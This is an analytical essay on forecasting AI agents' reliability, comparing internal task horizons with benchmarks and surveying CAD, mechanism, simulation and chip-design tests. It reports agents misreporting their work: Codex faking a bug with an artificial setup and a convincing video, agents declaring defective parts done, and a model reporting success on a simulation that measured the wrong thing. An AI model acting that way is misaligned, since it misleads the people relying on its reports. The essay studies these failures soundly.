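Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower ones.

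These rates are estimates, because nobody wrote a test for each request beforehand. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past work sessions as successes or failures. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain cases could greatly change the estimated success rate. Suppose agents succeed in 46% of sessions with a clear outcome, and a fifth of all sessions are uncertain. The true success rate would be 37% if all the uncertain sessions were failures and 57% if they were all successes. Some apparent successes may also be undetected failures, since TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

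Some of the improvement since March may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Its September report shows that use of agents grew in every category from January to August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If a fifth of all requests shifted from code for running finished models to monitoring, average success would rise by 11 percentage points even if the agents stayed the same, nearly half of the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate.

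### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these internal figures to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do. The 80% horizons he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of 16 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of nine minutes.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and a 41-fold gap is about 5.4. If the internal horizon grew as fast as METR's, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 15 months at 89 days per doubling, 22 months at 131 days, or 33 months at 197 days. METR's trend since 2023 gave September 2027 as the date for 80% success on 40-hour tasks. The same pace gives May 2029 if the starting point is 16 minutes in October 2026.

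More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, five more doublings could take much longer than 33 months.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we assume a logistic curve like METR's and place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes), two success rates are enough to draw a curve for each month.

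| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon barely grew. At that pace it would double every 19 months and take more than eleven years to go from 16 minutes to 40 hours. This check therefore supports Naam at 80%, but the 50% horizon alone would show nothing unusual.

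The 80% figures are fragile, though, because they come from extending a curve down to tasks about a tenth as long as the ones it is based on. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, but the 50% horizon would hardly change. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is probably partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment for bad requests and faulty tools.

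The benchmark side of his comparison is also an estimate. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, or about three and a half doublings. Naam's figure of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models comes from extending an index. He also cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates differ so much that the size of the gap is uncertain even before anyone looks at the internal data.

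### Vague requests

An agent can fail because the request was unclear or impossible, as with many of SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks. The Decoder reports that in one of them, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI's engineers and its AI reviewers agreed on only 74% of the 286 suspicious tasks they examined, so it is hard even to tell which tasks are badly specified.

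Bad requests lower measured horizons most at high success rates. If 30% of requests are impossible as written, no agent can succeed on more than 70%, so none will have an 80% horizon, however short the tasks. We can correct for this by dividing each measured success rate by the share of requests that are possible, then redrawing the curve. The table shows the corrected horizons for OpenAI's October rates alongside Naam's benchmark estimate of about 8.8 hours.

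| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest | Remaining gap | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 12-fold | 3.6 |
| 30% | 77 minutes | 7-fold | 2.8 |

The 30% row uses the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated were broken. Researchers' everyday requests could be worse, because researchers write them quickly, or better, because researchers can choose what to delegate. Naam's adjustment already covers some of this effect for OpenAI, so subtracting all of these doublings from his 33-fold gap would count part of the effect twice. He says his overall conclusions hold across the range of uncertainty he considered.

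A fixed share of impossible requests could also make the 80% horizon appear to stagnate while systems improve. If 30% of requests were impossible in both March and October, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have grown from 25 to 77 minutes. It would have doubled every 132 days, almost exactly METR's pace since 2023. The success rates alone don't show whether the impossible share is 30% or 3%.

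### Whose time, and which method

The gap also depends on whose working time each side uses. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, and that researcher is ten times faster than METR's testers, a task OpenAI puts at 16 minutes would take one of the testers 160 minutes. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or from five doublings to 1.7. Naam correctly replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, so the difference in working time can't fully explain them, but a tenfold correction would still remove two-thirds of the doublings.

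The correction might also be much smaller. OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If the AI classifier's estimates were for an ordinary skilled programmer, OpenAI's times and METR's are already roughly comparable.

Greenblatt's competing estimate is that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and in early 2026 he saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly. His estimate is for 50% success, where the gap seems smaller. According to Lee, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was twice its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours, roughly seven times a March internal horizon of 51 minutes. This gap would fit Greenblatt's estimate if specialists were about three times faster than METR's testers.

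OpenAI's method changed between its two reports, so a single trend line through both would be misleading. In the September report, a session could count as successful even if a researcher had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. In the November headline figures, a session with an intervention doesn't count as a success. Under this stricter measure, an agent gets no credit if an impatient researcher interrupts a run that would have succeeded, whereas METR leaves its agents alone until they finish or run out of budget. Naam's comparison of June with October is sound only if the figures for both months come from the November series.

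Google's nine-minute figure deserves less weight than OpenAI's. Google has published a chart for only one period, which is too little to calculate a trend, and Naam describes his adjustment for vague tasks and tool errors only for OpenAI.

### Poor specification or weak reliability

At their upper ends, the corrections for vague requests and specialist timing explain nearly all of the gap, leaving a difference of about 1.2-fold if 20% of requests are impossible and specialists are ten times faster than METR's testers. If instead every request is clear and the human times are comparable, all five doublings reflect agents being less reliable on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's published success rates are compatible with both scenarios.

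Differences between kinds of work give some reason to think that weak reliability accounts for a substantial part of agents' failures. If vague requests were the main problem, agents should do worst where success is hardest to define. But they succeed at 69% of communication tasks and only 25% of tasks writing code that runs finished models, where a researcher can usually say what the code must do and how fast. They also succeed at launching training runs only 35% of the time, though the test there is fairly clear, since the run must start with the right settings and keep going. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tasks may differ in length, and an AI classifier may be more lenient with a status update than with a program that crashes.

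Greenblatt's account suggests why agents might struggle with clear requests like these. A training run may be well specified, but testing a launch requires expensive computers, so an agent can't try it a thousand times. Many of the failures may occur on tasks that a person could check but the agent can't check cheaply. Cheap, small-scale trial runs might help with those failures, but better-written requests wouldn't help much.

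Agents also fail on tasks that are both clear and easy to check. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. The question has one right answer, and Luu gave the range of dates to search. Codex named several wrong changes, then claimed to have confirmed one with a test. When Luu asked for proof, it produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried it by hand and found that Codex had faked the bug with an artificial setup. The next change it named was correct, and Luu still considers the exercise a large time saver. This is one anecdote about an older model, but a better request would not have prevented the failure.

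OpenAI or Google could measure the two causes. They could draw a few hundred failed requests at random and have researchers rewrite each one until a colleague could complete it without asking questions. Rerunning the same agent on both versions would show how many failures better specification prevents. Timing a specialist and a newcomer on the rewritten tasks would replace the guess of "up to ten times" with a measurement. A forecast for well-specified software tasks would have to include whatever gap remained.

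## Where systems stand in mechanical and electronic design

AI agents can now build simple machine parts, and one 2026 model got every part in a small test right once it could measure its own work. Mechanisms such as latches and clocks are harder. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2026, got 22 of 46 to work in simulation. When agents had to pass a design through several programs in a fixed order, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded.

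Those results come from different tests. They are easier to compare when the tasks are sorted into difficulty levels, each containing tasks that agents should find about equally hard.

| Level | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A single part | A washer or a flange | The dimensions have to be right |
| 2. A part with interacting features | The jet-engine bracket | Holes, walls and loads affect each other |
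| 3. An edit under constraints | A wider hole in a part that may not use more metal | The rest of the design has to keep working |
| 4. A working mechanism | A door latch that opens and catches again | Parts have to move and push on each other |
| 5. A design carried across several programs | A housing whose screw holes match a circuit board | Every file has to survive the transfer |

The order is a guess about what agents find hard, and some of the evidence contradicts it.

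### Parts with the right dimensions

The test by Rodrigues and colleagues has 13 tasks covering the first three levels. Five are parts with one main feature, six are parts with several, and two are edits. The agent writes a short program that builds the part. CAD software then measures the part and applies the task's tolerance checks. There are 122 tolerance checks across all tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in a single pass and three times with measurements of its own part.

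| Model | Correct, single pass | Correct, with measurements | Silent failures, single pass | Silent failures, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85% | 95% | 8% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 54% | 18% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all 39 parts correctly, but they covered only 13 different tasks. If it always gets the same result on the same task, its failure rate on similar parts could still be as high as 21%. The parts are also standard and probably appear many times in the models' training data.

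Of the study's 31 silent failures, 19 came from two parts, the L-bracket and a plate with counterbored holes, which widen at the surface so that bolt heads sit flush. The L-bracket, whose brief was ambiguous, accounted for 13, and the auditing engineer accepted nine of those. The 31 include some from a third arrangement, in which one model planned, built and checked the part in separate roles. Excluding the L-bracket, silent failures fell from 11.1% of single-pass attempts to 1.4% of attempts with measurements.

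The improvement depended at least partly on requiring agents to see the final part's measurements before declaring it done. When agents got the same measurements without that requirement, 14 of 156 attempts failed silently instead of 5. That difference could be chance, but the share of "done" claims that were correct also fell from 96% to 68%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The requirement doesn't help when an agent ignores the measurements. One agent noted in its final reply that the hole through its bushing was half the required length, but declared the part done anyway.

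Load-bearing parts are harder to design. Agents in *Physics-in-the-Loop* could revise each design up to ten times. When they had finite-element results to work from, 49 of 83 designs had a safety factor in the required range, compared with 6 of 27 without those results. Most of the other designs made without them were too strong, and so heavier than necessary. A part with a good safety factor could still be unusable if it went outside the permitted space, as 86% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs and 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's did. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

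The full engineering briefs by Son and colleagues are harder still, and agents failed nearly all of them. This is partly because the chance of missing at least one requirement grows with the number of requirements. An agent that meets each of 12 independent requirements 90% of the time meets all 12 only 28% of the time.

### Changing a design that already works

Neither of the two edit tasks in the test by Rodrigues and colleagues produced a silent failure. In one, agents had to rearrange a circle of bolt holes, and in the other, they had to enlarge a hole without exceeding a limit on material. Edits may be easier than new parts because everything the agent leaves alone is already correct, but two tasks are too few to tell.

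Improving a design is a more demanding kind of edit. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 1,301 tasks that use 26 professional programs for mechanical design, simulation, machine-tool programming, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. A checker opens the agent's output files and tests properties such as dimensions, simulation results and connections. Most tasks count as solved only if the files meet every criterion. On optimization tasks, a design that breaks any constraint scores zero, and other designs earn partial or full credit for quality.

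The researchers ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 tasks. Of 231 attempts to optimize a design, 169 scored zero, 53 earned partial credit and 9 earned full credit.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* reports the most impressive redesign so far. GPT-6 Astra worked on a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, the metal is strained most at the bends of its zigzag struts, where damage begins. The agent had to reduce that strain without narrowing the channel, using more metal, or making the stent shorten more as it expanded.

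The agent could set roughly 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model, but the budget allowed only 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. Most optimization programs would need far more simulations to explore so many values. The agent reduced most of its designs to 27 to 40 separate choices by giving whole families of bends the same shape. It tried three concepts in the first round, and the best reduced the strain measure by 24%. Later rounds increased the reduction to 32%. The run took 35 hours and cost $19.44 in model calls.

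With the same budget, Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes parts by moving points on their surface, reduced the strain by 10% and then stopped improving. Starting from an early fix the model had proposed, Tosca reduced the strain to 20% below the original. The researchers accept that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings.

They also tested whether the agent was using the simulation results. After the first round, they swapped the results between bends so that the highest strains appeared in the wrong places. Of the 18 predictions the agent then made about which bends would be most strained, 14 matched the false results and one matched the real ones. So the agent was using the results, although its first ideas came from general knowledge of stents.

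The researchers deliberately had a person, not the agent, write the simulation set-up, which specifies the material, the supports, the contact with the balloon and what the simulation measures. In a separate trial, they asked six models to set up a simulation study of a bar whose best design was already known. Five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that ran without errors but measured the wrong thing, and reported success.

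An error of that kind is dangerous because nothing later in the process reveals it, and the agent can keep improving its score for the whole run while the real stent gets no better. The researchers also had to choose limits that the agent couldn't meet without improving the stent. Early on, the model sometimes lengthened the stent, which reduced its percentage shortening without any real benefit, so they set the limit in millimeters. They also wrote the code that turns the 1,650 values into a solid shape, and every new part would need its own version. The $19 doesn't include any of the researchers' work.

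The result rests on one model and one clean run, after a set of pilot sessions that helped to develop the method.

### Mechanisms that have to work

A mechanism can fail even if its parts are perfectly shaped. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FunCADBench, a set of 46 kinds of mechanism that includes clamps, winches, coin sorters and alarm clocks. The AI system is told what the mechanism must do and chooses the design itself. The researchers wrote a test template for each kind of mechanism, and an AI agent adapts the tests to each design, for example by finding the handle that a simulated hand should turn. The mechanism passes if it performs every function and its parts don't overlap.

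Four models had one attempt and three hours of working time per task. Of the 46 tasks, 34 were solved by at least one model. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 and Grok 4.6 solved 19. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall but solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All four did worst on tasks that depend heavily on contact between parts, such as catching, sliding, gripping or releasing. Grok solved 36 tasks when it could try each one up to eight times and consult its earlier attempts, but its single-attempt score of 19 is more relevant to a firm that needs the first attempt to work.

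GPT-6 Astra configured the tests in the final evaluation, in which it also competed. A program decided which models passed, and a different model won, so there's no obvious favoritism. Badly configured tests could still have wrongly passed or failed some models.

A gripper designed by Fable shows why contact is difficult. It passed a short test, but in repeated use the object tipped over after the first release and the second grasp missed it. A test with only one grasp would not have caught this fault. Fable widened the gripping pads and the support, and the second grasp then held with 14.4 newtons, above the required 10.

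The researchers also varied what help the agents received.

| What the agent had | Astra, tasks solved | Grok, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with tests of its own choosing | 8 | 10 |
| The full set of tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| The full set of tests, with details of each failure | 22 | 19 |

Access to a simulator was much less useful when agents chose their own tests. Astra tested one clock's timekeeping and its alarm striker separately, but never ran the full sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the finished clock, the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever. Astra's score of zero with pass-or-fail results understates its ability, because it sometimes submitted designs before their evaluation was complete.

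Simulated systems without CAD geometry pose a similar problem. Engineers use Simulink, a program for modeling machines and circuits as connected blocks, to study systems such as an aircraft's controls or a car's electric drive. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build 101 such models from written specifications in ten engineering fields. An initial check covers whether the agent delivered a model, whether it runs, and whether it contains the required parts and connections. Models that pass receive a score of up to 100 for qualities such as accuracy and recovery from disturbances.

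Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 42.9, followed by GPT-5.5 with 41.7. Opus delivered a model in 95% of runs. The model ran in 86% and had the required parts and connections in 77%. The other 23% of runs scored zero, so the qualifying models averaged about 56. Most of these models therefore work at a basic level but handle some conditions poorly. Two experts who rated 30 of them without seeing the scores ranked them in nearly the same order as the checker, so the scores seem to measure something engineers care about.

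On ten tasks that Opus usually did well, taking away its ability to run simulations cut the average score from 78.5 to 7.9, so agents in this kind of work depend on trying things out. Choosing tasks on which it had already succeeded probably exaggerates the drop a little, but not enough to explain it.

### Passing a design between programs

In tests by Gao and colleagues, agents' scores fell most when a task needed more than one program. The researchers compared each kind of task with single-program tasks, using the same model, software and kind of interface. Agents kept 68% of their single-program score when they had to work from drawings, 64% when they had to optimize a design, 30% when they had to choose the software, and 11% when they had to carry a design through several programs.

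Small errors in moving a correct design from one program to another can ruin it. In one run, a drawing lost its scale when the second program imported it. In another, a table of circuit-board dimensions had a wrong column name, so the next program couldn't use it.

However, agents often reach the same engineering goal when they can choose the method. In ten tasks, agents could install any software and were graded only on the final design, and they succeeded in 34 of 70 runs. Four of these tasks also have a version that prescribes the programs and steps. Agents failed all 28 runs of that version but succeeded in 13 of 28 runs when they could choose their own approach.

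Gao and colleagues conclude that handoffs between programs are the main obstacle. That is plausible, but the version with prescribed steps also tests the intermediate files as well as the final design. Of four failures they examined closely, two happened at a handoff and two inside a single program, including one in which the agent applied a pressure where the task called for a force. A firm whose procedures require certain programs should expect results closer to the 0 of 28, while one that cares only about the finished part can be more optimistic.

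The strongest models usually failed by stopping too early. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. Combined with their scores, these figures imply that about half of all GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and nearly two-fifths of Opus 5's ended with a wrong result that the model called finished. On Rodrigues and colleagues' simple parts, the figure was 14% in a single pass. The measures differ slightly, because some of the failed runs may have left files missing, which people would notice at once. Other errors are easy to overlook. In one run, the model cut a fluid channel from the wrong face of the part and reported that it had met every requirement.

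Every model did worse when it operated software through windows and menus than when it typed commands, and agents using windows and menus run out of steps more often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with commands, about the same as the two leaders, but 2.0 with a screen and mouse. A forecast about engineering software should therefore specify whether the agent can control the program with scripts.

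### Chips and circuit boards

Chip design suits automatic checking because each factory publishes detailed rules for what it can manufacture. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a list of transistors and their connections and asks them to draw the shapes that the factory will make. The checker tests the drawing against the factory's rules, calculates the unwanted electrical effects that the wiring adds, and simulates the circuit again with those effects included. Only layouts that pass get a score for performance and area. The 165 tasks cover 13 manufacturing processes, from 180 to 3 nanometers. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) has 353 tasks from the stage at which a large digital design becomes a physical layout, and its agents also work in a loop with professional design tools.

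For circuit boards, *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) asks agents to draw the copper tracks that connect the components' pins. Under its instructions, the agent must first connect everything, then avoid breaking design rules, such as the minimum gap between tracks, and only then shorten the tracks. The jet-engine brief has a similar structure. Gao and colleagues found that board layout was one of two kinds of optimization task that earned most of the partial credit. Agents could often produce a legal board, but rarely one of the best quality.

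Beginners can already design a simple chip with an agent's help. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students worked in eight groups with a chat agent, and every group designed a working chip for driving a display in a 90-minute session. The chips were small and used an old 130-nanometer process. The result shows that agents make chip design more accessible, but not how often an agent would succeed alone, since people were involved throughout.

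The most ambitious claims concern whole processors. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware research, cites two 2026 papers on an agent called Design Conductor. According to their titles, the agent built a 1.5-gigahertz processor that can run Linux and later took 80 hours to build a chip for running AI models. If the claims hold up, they are first successes at tasks far beyond any in the mechanical tests. A forecaster would want to know how many attempts they took, how much people helped, and whether anyone manufactured and tested the chips.

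### Whether the order of the levels holds

No study has tested the same agents at all five levels, and the figures in this table come from different models and checkers.

| Level | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 39 of 39 attempts correct for the best model, with measurements | Rodrigues and colleagues |
| 2, with loads | 49 of 83 designs had the right safety factor | *Physics-in-the-Loop* |
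| 3, as optimization | 62 of 231 attempts earned any credit | Gao and colleagues |
| 4 | 22 of 46 mechanisms worked for GPT-6 Astra | Zhang, Huang and colleagues |
| 5, prescribed steps | 6 of 168 runs succeeded | Gao and colleagues |
| 5, free choice of software | 34 of 70 runs succeeded | Gao and colleagues |

Comparisons within a single study support some parts of the order. Agents do worse on complex mechanisms than on simple ones, and much worse with several prescribed programs than with one. The evidence contradicts other parts. The simple edits at level 3 produced no silent failures, while parts at level 2 produced many. When agents could choose their software, they did about as well at level 5 as they did with commands in a single program, where the average score was 46.3. Agents that get many of the level 4 mechanisms to work can also fail on a loaded level 2 part with a long list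 of requirements.

The order of the levels is therefore provisional. The number of requirements, their strictness and the quality of the feedback seem to matter at least as much as the kind of object. Agents will probably reach some milestones out of order, so a forecaster would do better to measure a few tasks at every level than to assume that failure at one level rules out success at the next.

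### What makes physical design different from software

An agent porting a program can run its tests thousands of times, but a thousand simulations of the stent, run one after another, would take 83 days. The more detailed simulation, which models how the stent is squeezed onto its balloon and how damage builds up in the metal, took 17 to 39 hours per run, so the agent never used it. In the mechanism tests, simulation took up 75 to 85% of the agents' tool running time.

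Many simulations are quick, though. A full round of design and checking in *Physics-in-the-Loop* took about 29 seconds on average, because the parts were small and the calculation assumed they would bend only slightly. The jet-engine bracket has a similar kind of check, so its feedback speed is closer to a software port's than to the stent's. Slow simulation alone therefore can't explain why agents fail such briefs.

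Physical design also requires spatial judgment, but agents can mostly manage without seeing their designs. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 of the 46 mechanisms when it could see images of its designs and 20 when it couldn't. Gao and colleagues found that showing agents pictures of their work helped some models and hurt others. A picture can show that a hole is missing but can't confirm that a hole is exactly 15 mm deep. Agents do better with measurements, provided someone has chosen the right things to measure.

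Tolerances have no close equivalent in most software. Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance and got the same results, because most of the wrong parts had gross errors such as a missing counterbore. When they cut the tolerances to a quarter of their original values, silent failures among agents with measurements rose from 5 to 17 out of 156. Even these tolerances are loose compared with those for close-fitting parts, which are often a few hundredths of a millimeter.

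Finally, a simulation may describe a physical product badly, whereas software tests run the actual program. In the stent study, one of the agent's earlier designs reduced strain by 25% in the fast simulation but by only 14% in the detailed one. Damage at its worst spot fell by 63%, but slightly more of the metal passed the point at which the material starts to fail. Squeezing the stent onto the balloon also took about 16% more force, and some of its tips touched. The fast simulation couldn't have revealed either problem because it left out this step. Nobody ran the design with the 32% reduction through the detailed simulation.

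The mechanism tests are also simplified. To save time, the simulator can treat a pair of gears as a fixed ratio between two shafts, without calculating how the teeth touch. Zhang, Huang and colleagues 3D-printed several designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, and filmed them working. These prints show that some of the designs work despite real friction and imperfect parts, but not what share would.

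Agents are worst at preparing a design for manufacture. After a bracket passes its simulation, for example, someone still has to program the milling machine to cut it. In tests by Gao and colleagues, no model scored above 12.5 out of 100 on the 16 tasks that involved programming machine tools, and two models scored zero.

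## Finding what limits a system now and what will limit it next

An agent that gets 40 out of 100 brackets right could be bad at one step or mediocre at all of them. If one step causes most of the failures, a single improvement could raise the success rate sharply within months. If the failures are spread evenly, several abilities have to improve before the rate rises much. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to find out where the attempts go wrong.

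### Following 100 brackets through four steps

The forecaster first divides the task into steps whose results can be checked separately. For every failed attempt, they record the first step that went wrong. They then calculate each step's success rate among the attempts that reached it. Finally, they replace the lowest rate with a higher one and recalculate the success rate for the whole task.

For the bracket, the steps might be reading the requirements, building the geometry, setting up the simulation, and bringing every dimension within tolerance. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

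| Step | Success among designs that reach it | Failures per 100 attempts | Failures if geometry improves to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirements | 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometry | 60% | 39.6 | 2.0 |
| Simulation set-up | 85% | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Tolerance | 80% | 10.1 | 16.5 |
| Designs that pass | | 40.4 | 66.0 |

The pass rate is the product of the four rates, 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.40. Raising geometry to 98% gets about 38 more designs past that step, but 12 of them fail later, so the pass rate rises by only 26 points. Tolerance failures go up from 10 to 16 or 17 because more designs reach that step, although the agent is no worse at tolerances than before. An engineer who saw only the failure counts might think the update had made the agent worse.

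The same table shows that with geometry at 98%, tolerance is the new bottleneck, because perfect tolerances would raise the pass rate to 82% and a perfect simulation set-up would raise it only to 78%. If developers bring tolerance to 98%, the pass rate rises to 81%, and if they then bring simulation to 98%, it rises to 93%. A 99% pass rate needs an average of about 99.75% on each of the four steps. Even reading the requirements would have to improve, since its current 99% would use up the entire failure allowance by itself.

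The step with the most failures isn't always the one most worth fixing. Suppose geometry succeeds 75% of the time and tolerance 65%, with the other two rates unchanged. Out of 100 attempts, 25 fail first at geometry and 22 at tolerance. Eliminating the geometry failures would add only 14 passing designs, because many of the rescued designs would fail at a later step, while eliminating the tolerance failures would add all 22. The method therefore uses success rates among the attempts that reach each step.

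### How the diagnosis can go wrong

The person labeling the failures has to record where an error began, which may be several steps before anyone noticed it. If an agent misreads a 20,000-newton load as 2,000 newtons, the bracket it designs will fail the stress check, but the error to record is the misreading. Agents sometimes fix their early mistakes, so the label should identify the earliest error still present in the submitted design.

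Later steps also have less data. In the example, only about 50 of the 100 designs reach the tolerance step, and 40 of them pass. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 67% to 89% for that step and about 73% to 92% for simulation set-up, where 50 of 59 designs pass. These intervals overlap, so a hundred attempts are enough to show that geometry is the bottleneck but not which step will limit the system next.

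A more serious problem is that the designs that reach a late step may be the easy ones. If the agent tends to fail at geometry on complicated briefs, those briefs will probably also be harder to simulate. The overall pass rate would rise to only 57 or 58%, well below the 66% in the table, if the 38 rescued designs passed the simulation step 70% of the time and the tolerance step 65% of the time.

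A firm can address both problems by having an engineer do the weak step. The engineer draws a correct shape for all 100 briefs, and the agent takes over from there. Every brief then tests the simulation step, including those the agent would have failed earlier. This takes a lot of engineering time, but it lets the firm measure what it would otherwise have to calculate. The mechanism tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues allow a similar comparison. GPT-6 Astra did far better when the researchers supplied the tests and the details of each failure than when it chose its own tests, which suggests that deciding what to test was a major bottleneck.

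### Problems that appear once an earlier one is solved

In the bracket example, early failures hide later ones. The same thing happened in software over several years. Anand's blog post about changing his mind on AI lists developers' successive complaints. At first, AI couldn't write useful code. Then it could, but it had no information about the company's existing program. That mattered less once models could take in about 30,000 lines at a time, in early 2024. The next complaint was that AI couldn't fix a whole bug alone. In March 2024, the agent Devin raised the best score on SWE-bench from 2% to 14%. Now agents produce fixes faster than people can review them.

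People had no reason to worry about reviewing hundreds of AI fixes a week when there were hardly any. Anand's list omits complaints that never became bottlenecks, so it makes the sequence look more orderly than it probably felt at the time. But the last complaint on the list is about how much work people can get through, whereas the earlier ones were about what AI could do.

### The work left to people

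When part of a job becomes faster, the rest of the job determines how much time that saves. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this into a formula. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

An engineer might spend 40 hours on a bracket, with 24 going to drawing and simulating it and 16 to agreeing the loads with the customer, reviewing the result and dealing with the workshop. An agent that does the drawing and simulation ten times faster cuts the total to 18.4 hours, which makes the whole job 2.2 times faster. An agent that does them a hundred times faster cuts it to 16.2 hours, or 2.5 times faster. No agent can improve on 2.5 unless the other 16 hours also shrink. If checking the agent's work adds six hours of review, the first agent makes the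 whole job only 1.6 times faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

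The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how colleagues' output changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The code changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. AI helped much less with old code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance.

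Reviewers couldn't keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

In both periods, humans approved about half of pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Based on these figures, the total number of pull requests with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7. If the company had required the same share of reviews to include comments as before, and reviewers had worked no faster, it could have merged only about 1.7 times as many changes, instead of 3.1 times as many.

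The company avoided that limit by asking less of its human reviewers. It is still unclear whether this was safe. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Because the company had unlimited access to AI tools, they also regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

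Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. In open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no outside review or comment, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code across tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter, whether or not AI had written the code. The cause could be less attentive reviewers or longer pull requests.

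A forecaster should therefore be careful with figures for the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output has grown by less, because coding is only part of research. Using standard economic models, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

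The result depends heavily on how important code is to the final product. In one common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power between 0 and 1. If nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output when that power is one-third and multiplies it by 2.8 when it is one-half. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

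### Tests that turn out to measure less

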